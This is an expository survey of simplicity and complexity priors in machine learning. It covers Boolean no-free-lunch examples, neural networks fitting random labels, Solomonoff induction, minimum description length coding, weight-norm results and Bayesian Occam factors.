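# Simplicity and Complexity Priors in Learning and Generalisation

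## What a preference for simplicity is and why learning needs one

In machine learning and statistics, a simplicity prior is a weighting over candidate rules that favours simple rules over complex ones before any data arrive. ("Complexity prior" usually means the same weighting, with emphasis on the penalty for complex rules.) The weighting is explicit in Bayesian methods, while neural networks seem to have one that nobody wrote down. Every learner needs some preference among rules because more than one rule always fits a finite set of examples. Researchers often appeal to a preference for simplicity to explain why learning works.

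### A case small enough to write out

Three inputs, each 0 or 1, can form eight rows, from 000 to 111. A yes/no rule gives an answer for every row, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. In *Feasibility of Learning*, Lin gives a learner the answers for five rows: no for 000 and 011, and yes for 001, 010 and 100. The other three answers are hidden and could be filled in 2³ = 8 ways, so eight rules fit what the learner has seen.

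Nothing in the five rows separates these eight rules. On each hidden row, four of them give yes and four give no, so a vote among them ends in a tie. Whatever the learner guesses for the three hidden rows, its average score across the eight rules is one and a half out of three, the same as tossing a coin. Portland State University's *Learning Theory & Theory of Generalization* uses the same case to make the point that success on the seen rows has no bearing on success elsewhere. (The no-free-lunch theorems are the general form of this result.)

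More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Chan (2020), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, reveals a sixth row, 101, where the answer is no. Four rules still fit, and two of them are easy to put into words: "exactly one input is 1" and "an odd number of inputs are 1". They agree on 110 but disagree on 111. A reader who favours either rule is applying a preference that did not come from the six rows.

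The number of rules that fit grows quickly with the number of inputs. With seven inputs there are 128 rows, and after a learner has seen half of them, 2⁶⁴ rules (about 2 × 10¹⁹) still fit. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested a learner that picks uniformly at random among the rules that fit. It did no better than chance on the 64 rows it had not seen.

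### Terms

A hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to predictions, and the hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses a learner can choose from. A neural network's hypothesis is the function it computes. The network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and many different weight settings can produce the same function.

An inductive bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples, according to Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote. The term is neutral. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards hypotheses that are simple by some stated measure. A prior quantifies a bias by giving each hypothesis a weight before the learner sees any data. For networks, Mingard and colleagues use the prior over functions, which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function.

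Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, calculates how the error would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each change from a random batch of the data. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, commonly measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay continually shrinks the weights during training, so a weight stays large only if being large keeps the error lower.

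Generalisation is a learner's accuracy on data it did not train on. When those data come from a different source than the training data, this is called out-of-distribution generalisation.

### Forbidding rules and charging for them

A hard restriction removes hypotheses from the space. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* (artint.info) gives the example of a learner that considers only conjunctions (rules such as "the first input is 1 and the third is 0") instead of every Boolean combination of the inputs. No conjunction fits Lin's five rows. The yes rows 001, 010 and 100 have no input value in common, so the only conjunction that covers all three is the empty one, which answers yes to everything and gets 000 wrong. Adding more rows would not change this. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) treats this as a fundamental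 difficulty for any learner with a fixed language, which may be unable to describe the right concept and therefore unable to learn it.

A soft preference keeps every hypothesis and charges more for some than for others. The running example of Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, is a polynomial of high order, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxʲ, with the training objective

loss = −log p(y | f(x)) + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², where γ > 1.

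The first term measures how badly the curve fits the data. The second penalises each coefficient, and the penalty rises steeply with the power j. If the points lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty sets every coefficient from x² upwards to zero. If the points bend, including a higher power can reduce the first term by more than it increases the second.

Wilson compared a 2nd-order polynomial, an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty on three regression problems of differing complexity. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others at every sample size. He also cites work on networks with a soft preference for symmetry. These networks matched networks with the symmetry built in on molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, and did much better on data with only an approximate symmetry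 or none. He concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The symmetry results support this more strongly than the polynomial results, because the soft preference lost little even when the hard restriction was exactly right.

### What counts as simple

The charge in Wilson's polynomial treats high powers as complex. Other learners and other experimenters use other measures:

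- Program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program, on a fixed universal machine, that produces it. No procedure computes K in general, so experiments use compression as a stand-in. Mingard and colleagues write out a Boolean function as the string of its answers, one bit per row, and apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which exploits repeated stretches. Wilson uses the file size of a stored model as an upper limit. The broader term is description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis, or data, in a given code.
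- Number of parameters, meaning the count of adjustable numbers.
- Weight norm, as defined above.
- Smoothness or low frequency: how gradually the output varies as the input changes.
- Circuit or formula size: how many logic gates or symbols it takes to build the function.
- Sensitivity: the number of single inputs whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all rows.

These do not always agree, as the four rules that fit Chan's six rows show. The table counts two-input gates (AND, OR and XOR, which gives yes when its two inputs differ) but not negations.

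| Answer on 110 | Answer on 111 | The rule in words | Gates needed | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | exactly one input is 1 | more than 2 | 2.25 |
| no | yes | an odd number of inputs are 1 | 2 | 3 |
| yes | no | the third input differs from "first or second" | 2 | 2 |
| yes | yes | no short wording | more than 2 | 2.25 |

The odd-number rule, known as parity, ties for the fewest gates but has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any input on any row changes the answer. A learner that favours fewer gates prefers parity to "exactly one", while a learner that favours lower sensitivity prefers "exactly one", so the two predict different answers for 111. The third rule, which few people would think of first, is simpler than "exactly one" by both measures. The gate count also depends on which gates are allowed. Without XOR, parity needs a longer formula than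 any of the other three rules.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the simplicity of a single hypothesis is always relative to an encoding, and that a hypothesis with a short description in one encoding can have a long one in another. Solomonoff's prior, which weights hypotheses by program length, depends in the same way on the choice of machine. Counting parameters does not avoid the problem. The sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but varying it can produce every possible yes/no labelling of arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points. The family's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points it can label in every possible way, is therefore infinite.

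So a claim that a learner "prefers simple functions" has no definite meaning until its author specifies the measure of simplicity. The claim may hold under several measures at once, which experiments can test.

### Networks that can fit noise

Classical learning theory explained generalisation through capacity, which is the ability of a family of hypotheses to fit arbitrary data. The VC dimension is one measure of capacity and is a property of the whole family. If a family is too limited to fit arbitrary data, high accuracy on the training data will probably carry over to new data.

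Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this explanation covers neural networks. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained ordinary image classifiers on these data without adjusting the training settings. The labels no longer had any relation to the pictures, so a learner of limited capacity should have failed even on the training set. The accuracies below, in per cent, come from runs without weight decay or random cropping of the images.

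| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks memorised the noise almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. They also fitted images made of random pixels. In hindsight, the networks clearly had the capacity for this. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR10 at the image size they used, that is about 102,000 weights, and all four networks had more than a million.

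Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that SGD itself found the weights that fit the noise, so the capacity explanation can't be defended by supposing that SGD only reaches a small, well-behaved part of the hypothesis space. The usual restraints on training don't account for the difference either. The Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy on true labels with both random cropping and weight decay, and about three points less without them.

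Capacity alone therefore does not explain why these networks generalise when trained on true labels. Most of the functions that fit a training set perfectly are useless on new data, yet training repeatedly finds useful ones. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) states that training algorithms "appear to induce a bias that breaks the equivalence" among the models that fit perfectly.

Much simpler models behave the same way. Wilson uses a 150th-order polynomial with a penalty on high powers, which fits structured data sensibly but can also pass through every point of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel model, a kind of linear model, exactly to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got a test error of only 1.2%. They also showed that, for linear models, SGD started from zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm. But this did not explain why that solution predicts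 well, because a small norm was a poor guide to test error. When they changed the preprocessing, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 and the error halved to 0.6%.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily as that fraction grew. The networks had learned the real regularity in the clean labels and memorised the random ones. A random labelling is about as complex as a pattern can be, because it can rarely be described much more briefly than by listing every label. If these networks favour simple functions, the preference was weak enough that they could still fit 50,000 random labels.

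### Four fates of a complex pattern

"The network did not learn it" can describe several different situations, which call for different remedies. When a learner favours simple patterns, any of four things can happen to a complex one.

A complex hypothesis may be given a small but non-zero prior, so that enough data can still favour it. The cubic term in Wilson's polynomial is an example. Its coefficient stays at zero when the points lie along a line, but if they follow a cubic curve, the improvement in fit eventually outweighs the penalty on the term.

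If a pattern has zero prior probability or the model cannot represent it, no amount of data will let the model learn it. Mingard and colleagues built a learner that discards every function whose complexity exceeds a fixed limit. When the target function was above that limit, the learner typically could not fit even its training examples.

A pattern is unreached if the model could represent it but does not learn it within the data and training steps it gets. When Zhang and colleagues ran the random-label test on ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, their network stopped at 95.20% training accuracy, with about 61,000 images still wrong. They think different training settings would probably have closed the gap. Their result with weight decay is harder to classify. The small AlexNet reached 99.82% training accuracy on random CIFAR10 labels without weight decay but failed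 to converge with it. Weight decay in effect confines the weights to a ball of limited radius. Perhaps SGD could not find a solution inside the ball (unreached), or perhaps the ball contained none (excluded), and the failed run looks the same in both cases.

Finally, a pattern can go unused, which means that it is present in the network's internal activity but does not affect the output. Accuracy figures cannot show this. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes a near example, in which networks were trained on CIFAR10 images with random labels and then on new images with real ones. In some settings the first stage helped, so the networks had learned something useful for telling real classes apart even while their outputs reproduced random labels. The example is imperfect because the networks may well have used that same structure to memorise the random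 labels. A clear case would require showing both that the pattern is present inside the network and that removing it leaves the output unchanged.

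## Theory of description length and universal induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to every pattern a computer program can generate, and more weight to patterns that short programs generate. It is the standard formal model of a learner that down-weights complex hypotheses without excluding any of them. No program can compute the prior exactly, but its penalty for complexity is measured in bits, so one can calculate how much data a complex hypothesis needs before it becomes more probable than simpler ones.

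### Building the prior

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) obtains the prior by feeding random input to a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer if it receives the right program. The machine reads its program and writes its output bit by bit, and it cannot erase what it has written.

Toss a fair coin for every bit of the program. A particular program p with |p| bits then comes up with probability 2^(−|p|). A 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and each additional bit halves the chance. The prior probability of some data x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x, which is a sum over all the programs that produce x:

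M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over every program p whose output begins with x.

(The sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to the end of a shorter program already in the sum, since that would count the same coin tosses twice.) To predict the next bit, condition on the data so far:

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Conditioning removes the programs whose output disagrees with the data, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Suppose the data are 010101 and only three programs produce them. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, while a 14-bit program and a 16-bit program both continue with a 1. Their relative weights are 64, 4 and 1, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 64/69, or about 93%. If the next bit is 1 instead, conditioning removes the 10-bit program and the two longer programs share all the weight.

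Some programs write a few bits and then run forever without writing another. No general procedure can identify these programs in advance, which is why M is incomputable.

The prior also covers noisy patterns. A source μ is any computable rule that assigns probabilities to the next bit, such as "1 with probability 0.7". Up to a constant factor, M is a weighted average of all such sources, each weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), where K is again Kolmogorov complexity.

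### Dominance and the error bound

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. So, for every source μ and all data x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

This property is called dominance. (The constant factor just mentioned is left out here and below.) Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

A predictor's log loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, and 1 bit if it was 1/2. The total log loss of M on any data therefore exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, whether or not μ generated the data.

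If μ did generate the data, the inequality also limits how far the predictions of M can stray from the true probabilities. Pinsker's inequality states that, for a yes/no outcome, the squared gap between two probabilities is at most half the expected excess log loss, measured in natural logarithms. One bit is ln 2 in those units. Adding up over all time steps t gives

Σₜ E[(M(1 | x before t) − μ(1 | x before t))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ).

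According to Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff gave the first error estimate 14 years after his original paper. For a source with K = 100, the total expected squared error is at most 34.7, however long the sequence runs. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 3,470, and the error must tend to zero. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that M makes at most K(x) wrong predictions when the sequence is deterministic.

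The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A source can behave like a simpler one for a million steps and then change. Specifying the moment of change takes only about 20 extra bits, and the bound allows errors to cluster right after it. The bound is also an average over data that μ generates, so it gives no guarantee for inputs from a different source. For short sequences, it can be uninformative. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors in the first m predictions.

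### When a longer hypothesis overtakes a shorter one

A 20-bit hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻²⁰ and a 100-bit hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the prior odds favour the shorter one by 2⁸⁰ to 1, or about 10²⁴ to 1. If the longer one predicts better, saving 1 bit of log loss per observation, each observation halves these odds, and they are even after 80 observations. A saving of 1 bit occurs, for example, when the longer hypothesis correctly predicts each outcome with certainty and the shorter one gives each outcome a probability of one half. If the longer hypothesis saves only 0.1 bit per observation, the odds are even after 800 observations.

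| Observations, 1 bit saved each | Observations, 0.1 bit saved each | Odds, short to long | Weight on the long hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2⁸⁰ to 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 40 | 400 | 2⁴⁰ to 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 70 | 700 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 80 | 800 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 90 | 900 | 1 to 1,024 | 99.9% |

The general rule is

crossover = extra model bits ÷ bits saved per example.

A prior of one in 10²⁴ sounds hopeless, but evidence multiplies, so 80 observations of moderate quality are enough to overcome it. Doubling the gap in description length squares the starting odds and only doubles the data needed. The evidence builds up at a steady rate, yet nearly all of the change in the weights happens between the 70th and 90th observations. From outside, this learner would seem to know only the simple rule for a long time and then to switch abruptly. (Real data would blur the switch, because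 the saving varies from one observation to the next.)

The saving per example is an average, so rare patterns take many examples to learn. A long hypothesis that saves 1 bit on every tenth example has the same crossover as one that saves 0.1 bit on every example. If it saves 1 bit only once in 10,000 examples, the crossover moves to 800,000 examples. But if the short hypothesis gives probability zero to something that then happens, its log loss is infinite and it is ruled out immediately.

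### Two-part and prequential codes

The minimum description length (MDL) principle keeps this trade-off but replaces the shortest program with a code that people can compute. In a two-part code, one first writes down a model p and then writes the data with the help of that model. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply this to classification, where the data to encode are the labels y of inputs x:

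total bits = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x).

L(p) is the description length of the model in the chosen code, and the sum is the model's log loss on the labels. Choosing the model with the smallest total is the same as choosing the most probable hypothesis under a prior of 2^(−L(p)).

Each model's expected total description length grows linearly with the number of examples N, starting at L(p) and rising by the model's average loss with each example. The best model for a given N has the lowest line at that point, and two models' lines cross at the N given by the crossover rule.

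Marty and colleagues use this to analyse photographs of birds in which the background usually matches the label. Take three models, with invented numbers. One looks only at the background, costs 20 bits and loses 0.5 bits per photograph more than the true probabilities would. Another looks only at the bird and costs 100 bits, with an excess loss of 0.1. The third also works out where each photograph came from, and it costs 600 bits with no excess loss. The background model has the smallest total up to 200 photographs, the bird model from 200 to 5,000, and the third model after that. Only the bird model would survive a move to new locations, so more data first helps and later hurts. (They go on to test the rule on coloured digits.)

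A model may also never have the smallest total at any N. If the third model took 110 bits to describe instead of 600, its total would fall below the background model's at 180 photographs, before the bird model's could at 200. The bird model would then never have the smallest total, even though it has a non-zero prior and predicts better than the background model.

Two-part codes are awkward for neural networks because nobody knows a short way to write the weights. The smallest network in the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues had about 1.2 million weights. Listing them at 32 bits each takes 39 million bits, while listing the 50,000 CIFAR10 labels directly takes about 166,000, so for every network in those experiments, a two-part code that lists the weights this way is longer than the list of labels.

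Prequential coding avoids writing the weights at all. The learner predicts each label before seeing it, pays the log loss, trains on that example and moves on. Someone who runs the same training procedure can decode the labels in the same order, so the total loss along the way is a valid code length. The cost of the model is the part of this total that the finished model would not have paid:

model cost = total loss while learning − total loss of the final model on the same examples.

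If the loss averages 0.6 bits over the first 200 examples and stays at 0.2 afterwards, the model takes 200 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 80 bits to describe. This figure depends on the learner as well as the pattern, and Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm may contain prior knowledge that shortens the descriptions of some models. The dominance inequality has the same form, since it limits M's total excess loss while learning a source μ to at most K(μ) bits.

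### Where recovery fails

Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior by a measure of how well the hypothesis fits the data, so a zero prior excludes it permanently. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, conclude that every possible hypothesis, however unlikely, needs a non-zero prior.

Suppose a learner spreads its prior evenly over all possible biases of a coin, from 0 to 1. After n heads in a row, it gives the next toss a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads, so it appears to be learning. But the hypothesis "this coin always lands heads" is a single point on that scale and has zero prior weight, so its probability is still zero after a million heads. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, lists avoiding this problem among the advantages of Solomonoff's prior. That prior gives the hypothesis positive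 weight from the start, because a short program can print 1, standing for heads, forever.

Keeping only the best hypothesis can have the same effect as a zero prior. After ten observations at 1 bit each, the 20-bit hypothesis still leads by 70 bits. If the learner deletes the 100-bit hypothesis then, no later evidence can bring it back. An MDL learner that recalculates every total when new data arrive avoids this problem, but it still predicts with only the current best hypothesis. After 79 observations it gives the 100-bit hypothesis no weight, while a full Bayesian average gives it a third.

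Recovery also fails if the data or the computation runs out before the crossover. K measures a program's length but not its running time, so a short program may need more steps than any real computer could perform. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also penalises running time. Each doubling of the running time reduces a program's weight roughly as much as one more bit of length. A 20-bit program that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps then has a total penalty of about 120 bits, so it gets less weight than a 60-bit program that needs 2³⁰ steps, whose penalty is about 90 bits. The speed prior still gives a slow hypothesis some weight, whereas a learner with a fixed limit on steps excludes any hypothesis that exceeds it.

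Every computable learner fails permanently on some sequences. Sterkenburg gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence has a finite description. Yet the predictor has a loss of at least 1 bit at every step and never learns the pattern. The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor M, but only because no program can compute M. The claim that complex patterns just take longer to learn can therefore hold without exception for M, but not for any learner that can be built.

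Leike and Hutter describe a further failure, which arises when a learner's own actions determine what it observes. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans its actions using a prior of Solomonoff's kind. They construct a version of the prior that puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment predicts the same observations as all the others combined, so its weight never falls. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI then never makes the observations that would favour the right environment, even though the prior gives every computable environment a non-zero weight.

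### The choice of language

All of these lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which bounds the difference between machines. If machine V can run programs written for machine U by first reading an interpreter of c bits, then for every object, K measured on V exceeds K measured on U by at most c bits. An interpreter for V's programs that runs on U gives the corresponding bound in the other direction. Leike and Hutter infer that changing the machine changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant.

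The constant can be large compared with the amount of data. If the interpreters between two machines take 1,000 bits in each direction, switching machines in the example above could widen the gap between the hypotheses from 80 bits to as much as 1,100, or reverse their order. At 0.1 bit saved per observation, the crossover could move from 800 to 11,000 observations, which matters a great deal with a thousand observations but little with a billion. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large.

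Sterkenburg takes the objection further, pointing out that a suitable choice of machine can give any finite sequence almost any complexity. Two versions of Solomonoff's prior can fail to converge to the same predictions on some infinite sequences. Every predictor also has a matching code that gives short descriptions to the data to which it assigns high probability, so it counts as having a simplicity bias in some language.

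A natural machine would settle the choice, but nobody has found one. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt by Markus Müller, who weighted machines by how easily they simulate one another and looked for a stable set of weights, but no such set exists. One could also require a short interpreter on some reference machine, but that machine would also have to be chosen.

Neth (2023), as reported by Sterkenburg, argues that defenders of Solomonoff's prior face a dilemma because their usual answers to two objections do not work together. They respond to the objection that the prior is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and to the objection that it depends on the choice of language by pointing out that different versions of the prior agree in the long run on data from a computable source. But two computable approximations need not agree even in the long run.

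Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity plays any role in the theory. The proof of dominance uses only the fact that each source has a positive weight w, and it bounds the excess loss by −log₂ w whatever the weights are. The objection is sound for this guarantee. Some preference among hypotheses is still unavoidable, because infinitely many of them must share a total weight of 1, so all but finitely many must have tiny weights. The mathematics does not determine which hypotheses should get the larger weights.

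Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that no absolute measure of simplicity exists and propose measuring accessibility instead. In their example, writing out *Hamlet* takes the full length of the play, a compressed file is shorter, and a one-line download command is enough for someone with an internet connection. How much information someone needs to specify the play depends on what they already have, which the paper calls their information vantage point.

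Formally, the machine gets a second tape, q, that holds all the information available to the learner, including any programming languages it has. M^q is Solomonoff's prior for programs that can read q. The paper's main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor whose code is p:

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant,

where I(p : x) is the number of bits that access to p saves in describing the data x for someone who already has q. A rival with the test answers written into its code can beat M^q by as many bits as those answers contain. A rival whose code contains no extra information about the data cannot beat it by more than the constant. They also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing.

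One example uses whole numbers modulo 19, where counting returns to 0 at 19. The rules f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit the points f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Each rule belongs to a family of 361, so family size gives no reason to prefer either. Accessibility favours f(x) = x, because a short program can settle on it after seeing one point. To pick out the cubic before seeing all three points, a program would already need to contain equivalent information.

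This is a good reply to the complaint that the choice of language is arbitrary, because the learner's situation now determines most of that choice. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that M^q may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. M^q is also as incomputable as M, so Neth's dilemma about approximations still applies.

### Weight norm as a measure of program length

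Neural network training commonly penalises large weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one kind of network this penalty comes close to penalising long programs.

The network is a looped transformer. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes a sequence by letting each position draw information from other positions. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers over and over, and Musat's version gains one extra position of working memory on each pass. It can therefore carry out any computation that a program can. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum size. For any p ≥ 1, the theorem states that

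smallest possible Σ|θᵢ|ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Here the θᵢ are the weights, the minimum runs over all networks of this kind that compute the function f, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. With p = 2, the sum is the squared L2 norm of the weights. If the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, the sum is the number of non-zero weights.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks:

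- From network to program. A network with k non-zero weights can be described by listing them. After removing units that receive no input, each weight needs about log₂ k bits for its location and a constant number for its value. The program therefore has about k log₂ k bits, and K(f) cannot be larger than that.
- From program to network. To store a program of n bits, Musat places about n / log₂ n non-zero weights in a large, mostly empty grid. The information lies in which cells are filled. A small circuit reads the grid, and a fixed part of the network runs the program it contains.

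The logarithm appears because both the location and the value of a non-zero weight carry information. The bound converges to its limit very slowly. For a program of a million bits, n / log₂ n is about 50,000, but the more exact formula in the proof, n / (log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n), gives about 375,000 non-zero weights for the grid alone. A better construction might need fewer, but the theorem is not a guide to the weight norm of a network of ordinary size.

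Musat concludes that, as tasks grow more complex, a network trained with weight decay compresses the data about as well as the best two-part code based on K. This assumes that training reaches the lowest possible sum of the log loss and the weight penalty. The penalty strength must also match the complexity of the task, which a practitioner would not know in advance.

The result concerns global optima, the best weights that exist. It does not show that gradient descent finds them or that small random weights amount to Solomonoff's prior. Musat considers ever larger networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every sampled network produces no output. Musat leaves open whether the growing case could still yield a sensible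 prior over programs. Using the norm as an exponential penalty also fails. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and if their norms grow only as K / log K, their prior weights shrink too slowly for the total to stay finite.

Jacot (2025) has a similar theorem for ResNets, networks that add each layer's output to its input. As Musat describes it, the theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest weight norm of a ResNet that approximates a function, in terms of the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that does so. Circuit size differs from program length because a short program can loop a billion times without getting longer, while a circuit without loops may need separate gates for every step. Jacot's measure therefore penalises computation, much as the speed prior does. It also applies to networks without loops, which Musat's theorem does not cover. Ebtekar and colleagues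 caution that it is not yet clear whether practical training methods minimise the norm in Jacot's theorem.

Shaw and colleagues (2026), again by Musat's account, design a prior over transformer weights rather than analysing the usual weight penalty. Their prior depends on the algorithmic complexity of the function the weights compute. The resulting codes are asymptotically optimal, and the paper proposes a training objective for finding transformers that are simple in this sense. This objective penalises program length directly, but it cannot explain a simplicity bias in networks trained without it.

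## Theory of Bayesian evidence and generalisation bounds

Solomonoff's prior and the MDL codes penalise long hypotheses by design. Bayesian model comparison penalises flexible models even without an explicit penalty for complexity, because a model that can fit many different data sets has to spread its probability over all of them. Generalisation bounds limit how much worse a hypothesis can do on new data than on its training data. In both theories, a complex hypothesis needs more data but is not ruled out. Researchers dispute whether either theory explains why simple hypotheses predict well.

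### The evidence for a coin

Someone tosses a coin ten times and writes down the exact sequence. If the coin is fair, every sequence has probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. A more flexible model leaves the bias θ unknown and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its probability for a sequence with k heads is an average over θ:

∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ dθ = k! (10 − k)! / 11!

Bayesians call this average the evidence, or marginal likelihood. The table's last column gives the evidence under a different prior on θ, concentrated near one half (the even prior updated on 49 heads and 49 tails).

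| Heads in 10 tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias, even prior | Unknown bias, prior near one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | 1/1,074 |
| 7 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,320 | 1/998 |
| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/495 | 1/911 |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | 1/801 |

Suppose the fair coin and the flexible model, which has an even prior on the unknown bias θ, start at equal odds, so that neither is preferred for its simplicity. Five heads then favour the fair coin by 2.7 to 1, and nine heads favour the flexible model by 9.3 to 1. At its best value of θ, the flexible model always fits at least as well as the fair coin. For five heads that value is one half, which gives the same probability as the fair coin, 1/1,024. But most of the prior lies on values that fit worse, and they lower the average to 1/2,772. The ratio of the average to the best fit, here 0.37, is called the Occam factor, a term that the physicist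 David MacKay made popular. For nine heads the factor is smaller, at 0.23, but the best fit (1/26 at θ = 0.9) is so much better than the fair coin's that the flexible model is still favoured.

The penalty follows because probabilities must add up to 1. The even prior gives each number of heads from 0 to 10 a total probability of 1/11. With a fair coin, the probability is 25% for five heads and only 1% for nine.

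With more tosses, the range of θ that fits well narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so the logarithm of the Occam factor falls by about ½ ln n. The gain in log-likelihood from a better fit grows faster, in proportion to n. If 60% of the tosses are heads, the flexible model gains about 0.02 nats per toss (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, 1.44 bits), and its evidence exceeds that of the fair-coin model after about 105 tosses.

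The evidence penalises a model for assigning probability to data that did not occur. This penalty, the Occam factor, depends on the prior over the model's parameters and isn't a count of them, so a more complex model is not always penalised more. Both versions of the unknown bias have one parameter, yet the penalty for five heads almost disappears when the prior is concentrated near one half. Wilson makes the same point about a textbook example in which the evidence favours a polynomial of intermediate order over a high-order one, a result he attributes to a poor prior that treats all the coefficients alike. With a prior that favours small coefficients on the high powers, the evidence could favour a polynomial of any order.

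### Singular learning theory

If each parameter costs ½ ln n, a network with a million weights should need an enormous amount of data to justify itself. But this charge assumes that every parameter makes its own difference to the function, which is false for neural networks. If a network multiplies two weights and one of them is zero, the other can take any value without changing the output. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models of this kind. For n examples, it approximates the negative logarithm of the evidence around a solution by

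n × loss + λ ln n.

The loss is the solution's average log loss per example, and a Bayesian learner gives the most posterior probability to the solution with the lowest total. The learning coefficient λ measures effective complexity. It describes how fast the volume of weight settings with nearly the same loss as the solution shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. If every parameter matters separately, λ is half the number of parameters, which gives ½ ln n for the coin. In a network, λ is usually smaller.

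Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the excess loss is a² + b², 0.008% of the settings bring it below 0.0001, and λ is 1. If the model multiplies the weights and the excess loss is a²b², 5.6% of the settings bring it below 0.0001, and λ is ½. Both models have two parameters, but settings with a loss that low are about 700 times more common in the second.

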